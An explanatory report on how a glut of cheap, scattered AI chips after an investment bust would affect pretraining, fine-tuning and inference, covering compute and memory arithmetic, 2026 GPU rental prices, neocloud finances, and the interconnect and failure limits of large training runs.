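# What cheap, scattered AI chips would spread: pretraining, fine-tuning and inference after a bust

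## The main uses of AI chips and what each needs

Companies train and run most large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple arithmetic operations at once. Data centres usually hold them in servers of eight, called nodes. Very fast links join the GPUs inside a node, and a fast network joins the nodes at one site into a cluster. Large technology companies own many of these clusters. Others belong to neoclouds, firms whose main business is renting out GPUs.

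If the investment boom in AI chips ended in a bust, owners might have to rent out or sell chips for less than their full cost. The resulting glut would probably be scattered in lots of a few servers to a few thousand GPUs, with no fast links between them. This glut is only a scenario. In late 2026, many GPU rental companies were in financial distress, but most GPU rental prices were above their January level. The question is what a newcomer (a university, a small firm, a government without an AI industry, a criminal group) could do in a glut that it cannot do now.

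The answer depends on the job, because building a model and running it put very different demands on a chip.

### The life of one model

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Few developers publish what each stage of a model's life costs. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published these costs for Olmo 3, a family of open models in two sizes, the larger with 32 billion parameters.

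Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first 5.5 trillion tokens took 9.5 days on 512 NVIDIA H100s, which are data-centre GPUs, and then 35 days on 1,024. Two further short stages, on higher-quality data and on long documents, brought the total to about 47 days.

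Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, took about nine more days. The team first fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case problems with the reasoning written out. It then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote many attempts at each problem, the team's software scored them, and training made the successful kinds of attempt more likely. These jobs were smaller than pretraining. Each fine-tuning run used 256 GPUs, each run on answer pairs used 64, and a later extension of the reinforcement learning used 224 for 21 days. At $2 per H100-hour, the 56 days that led to the first reasoning model would have cost $2.75 million.

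Next comes inference, which means running the finished model to produce outputs. It continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

Pretraining takes most of the computation in the final training runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the base of a 32-billion-parameter model took 1.12 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour). Turning that base into a reasoning model took about 97,000 more, and turning it into a plain chat model took only about 7,000. The base figure slightly overstates pretraining because it includes one round of fine-tuning that both versions share. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar split for a smaller open model, with about 235,000 of some 250,000 GPU-hours going to pretraining and 4,000 to post-training. A newcomer who starts from somebody else's pretrained model therefore skips more than nine-tenths of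 the computation in the final runs.

The final runs are a minority of the work. Morrison and colleagues attribute 82% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours behind Olmo 3 to development, meaning experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings. The team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large one. Scattered servers could presumably run many of those small experiments, even if they could not handle the final run.

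### Four resources

A job can be limited by arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth or interconnect. Arithmetic speed is how many operations a chip performs per second. Memory capacity is how much data the chip's own fast memory holds, and memory bandwidth is how quickly the chip can read that data into its computing circuits. The interconnect is the set of links that carry data from one GPU to another, whether inside a node, between nodes or between sites.

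The online textbook How To Scale Your Model, in *All About Rooflines*, estimates how long a job takes from the time a chip needs for arithmetic and the time it needs to move data. A chip can usually do both at once, so the job takes at least the longer of the two times and at most their sum. When moving data takes longer, expensive arithmetic circuits sit idle. Most of what follows about scattered chips depends on which time is longer.

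### How much arithmetic

Two rules of thumb give the arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI set them out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To process one token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 6N per token, and for a training run on D tokens:

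C = 6ND

where C is the total in FLOP. The rule leaves out a cost that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once, so it undercounts somewhat for long documents.

For Olmo 3, N is 32 billion and D is 5.5 trillion, which gives about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and Ettinger and colleagues reached 41% of that peak, a share known as utilization. At that rate, training would take roughly 720,000 GPU-hours, which is ten years on a single eight-GPU server or 29 days on 1,024 GPUs. Based on the reported days and GPU counts, the real run used about 980,000 GPU-hours. Part of the gap is due to crashes and restarts, which the reported days include, and a little more is due to the extra computation for long text, which the estimate omits. The estimate is still within a third of the real figure, which is close enough to tell a feasible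 project from an impossible one.

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes 2N FLOP per token, or 64 billion for this model. A thousand-token answer would take an H100 less than a tenth of a second at peak speed, but popular models produce a great many answers. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) uses both the training and inference rules to find the cheapest model for a given amount of use. Under these rules, inference overtakes training in total compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, which for Olmo 3 would be around 16.5 trillion.

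### How much memory

The memory a model needs depends on how many bits the operator uses to store each parameter. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 32 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. An H100 with 80 gigabytes can hold any of these versions, with some room left for the text in progress. Storing numbers with fewer bits, called quantization, can reduce accuracy somewhat. Training a model takes several times more memory than running it, because the chips must also hold a proposed change for every parameter and running averages of past changes.

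Many of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts, which needs more memory than other designs for the same amount of arithmetic. The model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters that a given token uses are called active parameters, to distinguish them from the model's total parameters. The rules for arithmetic use the active parameters. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates training compute this way, with a correction for the overhead of sending tokens to experts. But the operator has to keep the total parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

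Kimi K3, an open-weight model (anyone can download, run and modify its parameters), shows how far total and active parameter counts can differ. *Kimi K3* (2026), from its Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of 896 experts at a time. NVIDIA gives the active count as 104 billion. Kimi K3 therefore needs a little over three times as much arithmetic per token as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but has almost ninety times as many parameters to store. Even at 4 bits each, those parameters fill about 1.4 terabytes, more than two eight-GPU H100 servers can hold.

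The same effect appears at a much smaller scale. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a comparison of two models with nearly equal scores on a small set of school mathematics problems. The first, with 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active, took about 70 gigabytes of memory and produced 4,618 tokens per second. The second, an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters, all of them active, took 17 gigabytes and produced 12,767 tokens per second. The models differ in more than design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the experts, but it does show that a model's active parameter count alone is not enough to predict its hardware needs.

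### Reading memory, and talking to other chips

A chip's memory capacity limits the size of the model it can hold, and its memory bandwidth limits how fast it can generate text. To produce one token, the chip has to read all the parameters the token uses. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading Olmo 3's 64 gigabytes of parameters takes 19 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for the token takes about 0.065 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip would produce about 50 tokens per second, and its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

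Serving many users together makes better use of a chip, because one reading of the parameters then yields a token for each user. According to How To Scale Your Model, an H100 becomes limited by arithmetic only at about 300 tokens per reading. Pretraining easily exceeds that number because it processes huge batches of text at once, and so does the first step of inference, in which the model reads the user's prompt. Eric Schreiber explains on the website of the AI company Aleph Alpha that arithmetic speed limits the reading of a prompt, while memory bandwidth limits the writing of the answer. Reinforcement learning needs both, because the model generates attempts through inference and then trains on them. Morrison and colleagues found that in post-training the Olmo 3 reasoning model, generating attempts consumed 87% of the energy, and the GPUs that did the training sat idle about three-quarters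 of the time, waiting for text.

Interconnect matters whenever a job needs more than one chip. In the most common way of splitting up a training run, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, work on different text, and average their changes after every batch. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how long this would take over home internet connections for a model of 671 billion parameters, which needs about 235,000 such exchanges. At 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Servers from a failed data centre would have better connections than a home, but even with a link a hundred times faster, the run would take about fifty years. Methods that exchange less data, less often, greatly shorten this time, with some loss of quality.

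Inference on a model that fits inside one node needs hardly any outside bandwidth, because only the users' text goes in and out. A model spread over several chips needs better links between them, because the chips must swap intermediate results for every token. Delay limits these exchanges more than data volume does. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* puts the fixed delay of one common exchange within an H100 server at 30 microseconds, even when the GPUs share a single byte, and finds that such delays are a main limit on fast inference. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more closely linked chips.

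Selling servers separately directly removes only one of the four resources, the network between them. Each server keeps its arithmetic speed, memory and memory bandwidth, but it can no longer pool memory with other servers for a model too large to fit on one.

### Three forms of cheap compute

How much of the network survives depends on how the chips reach the newcomer, and "cheap GPUs" can mean three quite different things.

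A newcomer might rent a whole cluster with its network still in place. The owner supplies power and staff, and the customer pays only for the weeks it needs. If the job fits in one cluster, the glut lowers the price, and the customer doesn't need that cluster to be connected to others elsewhere. The owner can still turn a customer away or end the lease.

A newcomer might instead buy a whole cluster from a bankrupt owner or its creditors. The network can stay intact this way too, particularly if the machines remain in their building. The buyer needs far more money upfront, a power supply and people who can run the site, but it keeps the chips for as long as they last and doesn't depend on a landlord.

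The liquidator might instead break up the cluster and sell the servers one by one to many buyers. Each buyer would get only eight well-connected GPUs. A single buyer who collected enough servers could build a new network to connect them, but many separate owners would have to cooperate over the internet, which is an organisational problem as well as a technical one. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call training "distributed" when one party coordinates several sites, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the chips and no central party is in charge. The potential pool of chips is large, since Epoch AI estimates that the biggest data centres each held less than 2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but most of the remaining compute has owners with other plans for it.

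### Which uses would suffer most

These requirements suggest that fragmentation hurts pretraining most and inference least, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in between. This could prove wrong if training methods that communicate little make pretraining on scattered chips practical, or if open models grow too large for any single server to run. Kryś and colleagues expect post-training to suit scattered chips well, but they also note that running open models at large scale still takes specialised hardware that most actors cannot afford. The last row of the table describes only running one copy of a model, not serving millions of people.

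| Use | Arithmetic | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Very high: 6N per token, over trillions of tokens | Several times what running the model takes | Seldom the limit | Very high: an exchange after every batch |
| Fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's outputs) | 6N per token, over far fewer tokens | As for pretraining, unless most parameters stay fixed | Seldom the limit | High within the job, but the job is small |
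| Reinforcement learning | Moderate to high | Room for copies that write and copies that train | High while writing attempts | Moderate: new parameters must reach the writing chips |
| Inference, one copy | 2N per token | All parameters, active or not | High while writing answers | Very low if the model fits in one node, high if it does not |

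## What a bust would put on the market

The AI boom could end badly for the owners of chips without making the chips cheaper to use. In a financial bust, lenders and shareholders lose money because a company earned less than they expected. A compute glut means that owners have more working chips than they can rent out at prices that cover their full cost, and some chips stand idle. A neocloud that borrowed too much can go bankrupt while all its GPUs are in use. Whoever takes over the chips, even at half their original price, has no reason to charge less for them as long as customers are queuing.

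Mark McDonald of the research firm Gartner told the trade publication IT Brew that when a neocloud gets into trouble, "the assets don't go away". He expects them to change hands, probably at a new price. Newcomers who want cheap compute therefore need a glut, which a wave of bankruptcies does not guarantee.

### Neoclouds in the autumn of 2026

Neoclouds were in real financial trouble. Hindustan Times' *Neocloud stocks fall as Elon Musk warns* reports that in October, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two of the best-known neoclouds, had fallen more than 30% in a month, while shares in Iren, another neocloud, had fallen about 40%. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a level that investors associate with distress. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18% by late November. It also reports that the debt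 of Nscale, which hopes to list its shares, grew from $137 million to $5.5 billion in three months, and that Nvidia trimmed its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion.

Revenue at CoreWeave and Nebius more than doubled, according to an analysis by the data company GlobalData reported in IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026). But a neocloud has to build and equip a site long before the site earns anything, and it does so mostly with borrowed money. If lenders pull back, it can fail even with a full order book.

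Kulp reports a Gartner forecast that about four in five neoclouds may fail or be acquired by 2030. According to Mint (2026), Gartner is pessimistic because owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their spending, financing and a 12% return, and it expects at most $3.6 trillion. Credit Benchmark, a financial data company that Kulp also interviewed, put the chance of a neocloud defaulting within a year at 4.8%. If that rate held for four years, about 18% would default, so most of Gartner's four in five would have to be acquisitions, unless defaults became much more common.

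The loudest warnings came from people with money at stake. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to any company without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, and that few of the 200-odd neoclouds would survive. His company SpaceX also rents out GPUs, so it stands to gain if customers and lenders lose faith in smaller rivals. Musk was replying to Chamath Palihapitiya, founder of the investment firm Social Capital, who came closer to predicting a glut. Palihapitiya warned that in 2027 some computing capacity might run without earning back its cost of capital and some might sit idle. Such a forecast can also change the value of an investor's holdings.

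Shortly before Musk's post, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that demand was extremely strong and that neoclouds mainly lacked money. Nvidia sells them their chips and owns stakes in several. Executives at Nebius and Iren also reported no weakening of demand. All three companies have an interest in reporting strong demand, so chip rents are better evidence than their statements.

### What a GPU-hour cost

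GPU rents rose for most of 2026. Sternstein (2026), in the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's newsletter *Charts of the Week*, used prices from the data company Ornn to show that every GPU model in the series, including the six-year-old A100, cost more to rent in October than in January.

Press reports of these charts disagree about the size of the rise. Asianet Newsable reported increases since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100. The Russian site iXBT, in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gave 143%, 111% and 54% for the same chips, and 9% for the A100. iXBT probably misread the chart, because its lowest and highest figures match a different comparison. Sternstein wrote that prices were between 9% and 143% higher than they would have been if the chips had lost value evenly over six years. He also conceded that A100 and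 H100 rents had spent more time below that baseline than above it, and that the strong rise began only in April.

Even when copied correctly, published rents differ because they measure different things. Transaction prices come from completed rentals, while listed prices are what providers advertise, so they include expensive offers that nobody accepted and leave out private discounts. In mid-October, a transaction index for the H100 stood at $2.74 per hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Amazon's listed price for H100s in reserved blocks was higher still, rising from $5.19 in August to $5.97 in October (Westenberg, *Is Compute the New Oil?*, 2026).

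An implied price is calculated from other figures, for instance by dividing a contract's value by the GPU-hours it covers. In *How Large is the AI Circle?*, Tunguz calculated from SpaceX's share prospectus that its negotiated rents came to $5.27 per GPU-hour, and from a later filing that it actually earned $2.44. Ornn's spot price for a B200, which is for immediate rental without a long contract, was $8.77 at the time. Implied prices can average old chips with new ones, and they fall if some chips earn nothing while the owner is still installing them.

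Rental price trackers can give different figures for the same chip in the same week. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, at $10.85 per hour, while Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) cites $7.19 from another tracker, Liquid Compute. A tracker's trend is therefore more reliable than its price level. EconoTimes also listed the H100 at $2.95 and the H200 at $6.88. The two chips have the same peak arithmetic speed, but the H200 has more memory and reads it faster, so customers in 2026 may have been paying largely for memory.

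### The first price cuts

In late November rents fell, at least for some customers. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, summarises a note on SpaceX that the research firm SemiAnalysis sent its clients. According to the note, SpaceX had cut its spot rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35%, from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. It was also looking for new tenants for H200s from early 2027 at about $5 per hour, compared with Ornn's market price of $6.53 at the time of the note.

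These H200s appear to be a block of about 50,000 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, may stop renting. Neither company has confirmed this, but Anthropic's prospectus shows that it could leave. The fixed terms of some of its SpaceX contracts end in January and March 2027, and either side can then withdraw on 90 days' notice. Before the note appeared, Musk claimed that Anthropic would very probably keep renting and wanted much more.

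Musk's answer to the note matters more for newcomers. He said that rents were rising for large, complete clusters with the fast networks that training needs, but falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs (IT之家, *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁*, 2026). He has an interest in this account, because SpaceX sells large clusters. If he is right, the kind of compute that a bust would scatter gets cheaper first. New Street Research offers a less dramatic reading in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), which is that SpaceX had been charging small customers a premium and merely brought their prices close to what Anthropic and Google already paid.

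Other sellers were cutting prices too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply at the end of November, and NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays its details. An executive at an inference company said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40% in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs the inference company Featherless AI, had signed three- to five-year leases at up to 20% below October's average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly offering capacity they had rented and no longer needed.

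These are only a few accounts, and most deals in this market are private. In the broader data, rents fell less and less evenly. According to Ornn, by 24 November H200 rents were 16% below their peak for the month and B200 rents about 9% below theirs, while B300 rents had fallen 24% since mid-October. EconoTimes reported that H200 rents rose almost 15% and B200 rents almost 5% over the week to 28 November. Rents had climbed so steeply since spring that most were probably still well above January's level.

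Some of the new supply came from a legal change rather than weak demand. On 16 November the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and operators in South-East Asia lost customers. Freedom Bunker cites a Goldman Sachs specialist who saw an unusually large number of used B300 systems come up for sale afterwards. In China, resellers were asking about $3 million for an eight-GPU B300 server that costs $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. Evidently, one place can have a glut while another has a shortage if the law stops chips from moving between them.

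### How low rents could go

Ken Griffin, founder of the investment firm Citadel, compared GPUs in the autumn to the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid around 2000. He warned that prices will go into "freefall" if supply passes demand. IBTimes UK's *Freefall* explains that owners with idle chips will undercut one another because renting out an installed GPU for another hour costs them little.

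The fall would have a floor. An owner without debt gains from renting at any price above the costs that renting brings with it, which are electricity, hosting and repairs. The purchase price no longer matters, since the money is gone either way. If e is the cost of electricity per hour of use, h and r are hosting and repairs per hour of the calendar, and u is the share of hours that customers pay for, the owner keeps the chip running as long as the rent p satisfies

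p > e + (h + r)/u

The table shows this calculation for one H100 that customers use all the time (u = 1). The inputs are assumed round numbers, and real costs vary considerably between sites.

| Cost | Assumption | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.3 kilowatts for the GPU and its share of the server, plus 30% for cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.14 |
| Hosting, including staff | $100 per kilowatt per month | $0.18 |
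| Repairs | 5% a year of a $25,000 purchase price | $0.14 |
| Total | | $0.46 |

If customers used the chip only half the time, the floor would rise to $0.78, because hosting and repairs cost the same whether or not the chip is in use.

An owner in debt needs a much higher rent. Suppose the owner borrowed the whole $25,000 at 15%, a yield that some of CoreWeave's debt had reached, and must repay it over five years. The payments come to about $7,460 a year, or $0.85 an hour, so the H100 has to bring in $1.31 an hour. At a rent of $1, the borrower would go bankrupt, but a successor who got the chip free of debt would make $0.54 an hour. Bankruptcy can therefore prolong a glut, because it passes the chips to owners who can profit at low rents.

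On these assumptions, H100 rents in late November, at $2.95 an hour, were still far above the level a glut would bring. They would have to fall by more than half before a fully occupied chip no longer covered its full cost, and by about 84% to reach the floor. The GPU time behind the first Olmo 3 reasoning model cost $2.75 million at $2 per hour, and would cost about $630,000 at the floor.

Rents might never get that low. Cheaper compute would attract new users, and their demand would slow the fall. An owner can also sell the chip, or unplug it to free electricity for a newer chip that earns more per kilowatt. Palihapitiya attributes the strength of H100 rents to a shortage of power, and where that shortage lasts, old chips have to earn enough to justify the power they use.

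### The size of the blocks

There is little evidence on how many GPUs neoclouds hold in one place, and the examples that reach the news are probably larger than most. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX covers more than 220,000 GPUs at one data centre, and the 50,000 H200s may be only part of that total. Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026) reports that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of the Singapore neocloud Megaspeed, rented a more ordinary 18 megawatts from the data-centre company DayOne. By the power figures in the table, that would run roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller operators fall below Musk's line of 5,000 GPUs, but they may still have as many in one place as the 1,024 that pretrained Olmo 3.

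The biggest blocks of GPUs are the least likely to reach newcomers. Waters describes a $4.5 billion loan that banks were arranging for CoreWeave, secured by GPUs and a contract with Meta. If CoreWeave failed, those lenders would want to keep the machines together and running, since Meta's payments depend on it. Creditors of a small operator without such a customer have less reason to delay a sale.

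Breaking up a cluster destroys part of its value. Someone who buys a single server doesn't get the network, whose switches and cables fit one layout of machines. The buyer also has to replace the cooling, which is hard because an eight-GPU H100 server turns about ten kilowatts of electricity into heat, far more than an ordinary office can remove. Many Blackwell chips come in liquid-cooled racks of 72, which a seller cannot easily divide. The buyer also doesn't get the technicians who replaced failed parts and kept the software working, and would have to hire others or learn the work.

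Creditors know this, so they will usually try to sell or rent out a working cluster whole, particularly if complete clusters earn the premium that Musk describes. They have less choice when a data centre evicts the chips' owner. In late November DayOne told its lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days, after the US government had blacklisted the parent company. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had already replaced Megaspeed with a new tenant in February. A landlord with power and cooling finds a new tenant quickly, but the evicted owner has to find another site for the machines or sell them.

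## Why frontier pretraining needs closely connected clusters

Pretraining is a long series of small corrections to one set of parameters, and each correction depends on the one before. All the chips in a pretraining run therefore have to synchronize the parameters every few seconds, and one slow link can delay thousands of GPUs.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch, usually a few million tokens of text. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model's layers in order, and the model predicts each next token. The software compares the predictions with the real text to calculate the loss, which is higher when the predictions are worse. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter were changed slightly on its own.

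Chips that worked on different text now hold different gradients, so they exchange and average them. The software then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step begins. In synchronous training, no chip starts the next step until this exchange is complete.

A large run repeats this cycle around a million times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a schedule of 1.2 million steps for Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes runs at Meta in which a step took about 20 seconds.

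### Four ways to divide the work

Developers have four main ways to divide a training step among chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how much data each one moves.

Data parallelism is the common arrangement in which several full copies of the model, called replicas, work on different text. They average their gradients once per step in an operation called an all-reduce. Adding up one number from K replicas takes at least K − 1 messages to bring the values together and another K − 1 to carry the total back. Each replica therefore receives, on average, 2(K − 1)/K numbers per parameter, or almost 2 when there are many replicas. This is a lot of data, but the gradients for the last layers are ready first, so the chips can send them while they work on the earlier layers.

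Tensor parallelism splits the tables of numbers inside a single layer across several chips, which each compute part of the same multiplication. The chips have to combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications before starting the next. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that developers use this method only over very fast links with little delay, such as NVLink, which joins Nvidia GPUs inside a server.

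Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers of the model. Each chip passes its results, called activations, to the next. These are only a few thousand numbers per token, but the later chips sit idle until the first results reach them. To reduce this waiting, developers split the batch into smaller pieces and feed them in one after another. With P chips and m pieces, each chip in a simple pipeline is idle for (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time. Eight chips would be idle 47% of the time with 8 pieces and 18% with 32. Newer schedules can remove nearly all of this waiting, but they use more memory.

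Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. It places different experts on different chips, so each token's activations have to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back in every layer. The traffic grows if the model sends each token to several experts.

| Method | What it splits | What the chips send | How often | Link it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients for all parameters | Once per step | High bandwidth, but tolerates some delay |
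| Tensor parallelism | The calculations inside a layer | Partial results for every token | After every one or two multiplications | Very high bandwidth and very low delay, usually inside one server or rack |
| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | Activations for every token | At each boundary between stations | Moderate bandwidth |
| Expert parallelism | The experts in each layer | Activations for every token | In every expert layer, there and back | High bandwidth and low delay |

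Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, was trained on 4,096 GPUs, divided into 64 replicas with eight pipeline stages of eight GPUs each. Meta arranged Llama 3's training similarly, with tensor parallelism inside single servers and data parallelism across the longest distances.

For a rough calculation, suppose 4,096 H100s, divided like Falcon's, train a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token on batches of about 4 million tokens. At 40% utilization, the arithmetic for one step takes 1.1 seconds. In that time each GPU has to receive about 4 gigabytes for data parallelism, 2 for pipeline parallelism and 75 for tensor parallelism. NVLink, at about 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, can deliver the 75 gigabytes in 0.17 seconds. A 400 gigabit-per-second (Gbps) network link would need 1.5 seconds, longer than the arithmetic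 takes.

### The gradient traffic of a 70-billion-parameter model

Servers from a broken-up cluster would still have NVLink inside them, but to train a model together using data parallelism, they would have to combine their gradients over the network between them. Suppose each eight-GPU server holds a full copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, and the servers split the optimizer's running averages between them to fit everything in memory. At 16 bits per number, the gradients take up 140 gigabytes, and each server receives about 280 gigabytes in the all-reduce that combines them at every step.

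With 128 such servers (1,024 H100s) and a batch of 4 million tokens, the arithmetic takes about 4 seconds per step. A common rule for using compute efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which here means 1.4 trillion tokens, or 350,000 steps. The arithmetic alone would take about 17 days.

| Connection of each server | One exchange | All 350,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 6.2 hours | About 250 years |
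| 1 Gbps | 37 minutes | About 25 years |
| Eight links of 400 Gbps | 0.7 seconds | 2.8 days |

In a cluster, much of the data exchange between servers overlaps with the backward pass, so it adds less than 2.8 days to the run. Over a 1 Gbps office connection, the GPUs would sit idle waiting for data more than 99% of the time. Each server would need about 550 Gbps just for the exchange to take no longer than the arithmetic, unless the developer chose a training method that requires less communication.

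### Why more chips do not simply shorten a run

A developer who doubles the number of GPUs can double the batch or give each GPU half as much text per step. Larger batches allow fewer steps, because averaging over more text gives a more accurate gradient. But past a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra accuracy helps little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier research for how far one step lowers the loss:

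progress = maximum progress / (1 + s/b)

where b is the batch size and s measures how noisy the gradient is. When b equals s, a step achieves half the maximum. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, so twice the arithmetic brings only a third more progress per step. The useful batch size grows as the model improves, and Meta raised Llama 3's from 4 million tokens to 8 million and later to 16 million.

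Adding GPUs without enlarging the batch leaves each GPU less arithmetic to do, but each replica still has to receive all the gradients. In the example above, going from 1,024 GPUs to 8,192 would cut the arithmetic from 4 seconds to about half a second, while the exchange would still take 0.7 seconds.

Good engineering can keep the loss small. Llama 3's utilization fell only from 43% to 41% when Meta went from 8,000 GPUs to 16,000. A less experienced team may lose more at first. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on newer B200 GPUs. When the team expanded from 16 servers to 60, throughput fell from 5,500 tokens per second to 4,267, presumably per GPU. If so, 3.75 times as many GPUs gave only 2.9 times the speed until the developers changed how they divided the model.

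Latency, the delay before any data arrives, also rises with the size of a cluster, because messages pass through more switches and longer cables. In Meta's network of about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that latency was 7 times as high between racks as within one rack, 15 times as high between zones of a building, and 30 times as high between buildings. Faster links don't remove this delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it negligible for runs of the size common in 2024, because it is only microseconds inside a cluster, while a typical multiplication in training takes a GPU 1 to 10 milliseconds.

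### When one failure stops every chip

If one GPU fails during synchronous training, the exchange cannot finish and all the others have to wait. The operators then replace the broken server and restart the job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs. The team had hardware problems almost every week and kept four spare servers ready.

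Training jobs that use more GPUs fail more often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites figures from Meta of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and one every 2.7 hours for Llama 3 on 16,000. The Llama 3 figure seems to include planned stops, since Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned. Llama 3 still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, because software handled nearly all the restarts with little human help.

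This approach becomes very inefficient at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that something fails every 18 minutes, about three times as often as the failure rate in their own 32,000-GPU run would suggest. A restart takes up to 10 minutes, partly because reconnecting the GPUs takes about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds with 16,000. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%.

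One proposed remedy is to restart only the replica that contains the broken GPU while the others keep training. There are usually 10 to 20 replicas in total. The restarted replica copies the current parameters from a healthy one and rejoins by sending a gradient of zero for one step. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause from 10 minutes to 3, which would raise the share of time spent on useful training to about 80%.

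Some faults don't stop the job. In silent data corruption, a GPU gives wrong results without reporting an error, and the gradient exchange can spread them to every replica. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during Gemini's training. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

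For a newcomer with about a thousand GPUs, restarts are a much smaller problem. At Meta's rate of one failure every 7.9 hours, a ten-minute restart takes up about 2% of the time, and the team also loses any work done since the last checkpoint. Silent faults may be more troublesome, because a buyer of used servers won't know which ones Meta's engineers would have thrown out.

### How large a run can get

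Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also estimated how large a training run can get before moving data wastes much of the hardware's capacity. Their best guess for a three-month run on H100s is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, beyond which utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

The limit follows from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, under which doubling a model's size also doubles its training text and so quadruples the total arithmetic. The arithmetic within one step grows more slowly, because batches cannot grow indefinitely. To finish in three months, the developer has to spread each step over more GPUs, so each GPU gets smaller tables of numbers to multiply. Multiplying two square tables with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. As d shrinks, arithmetic shrinks faster than data movement, until the chip spends most of its time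 waiting for data.

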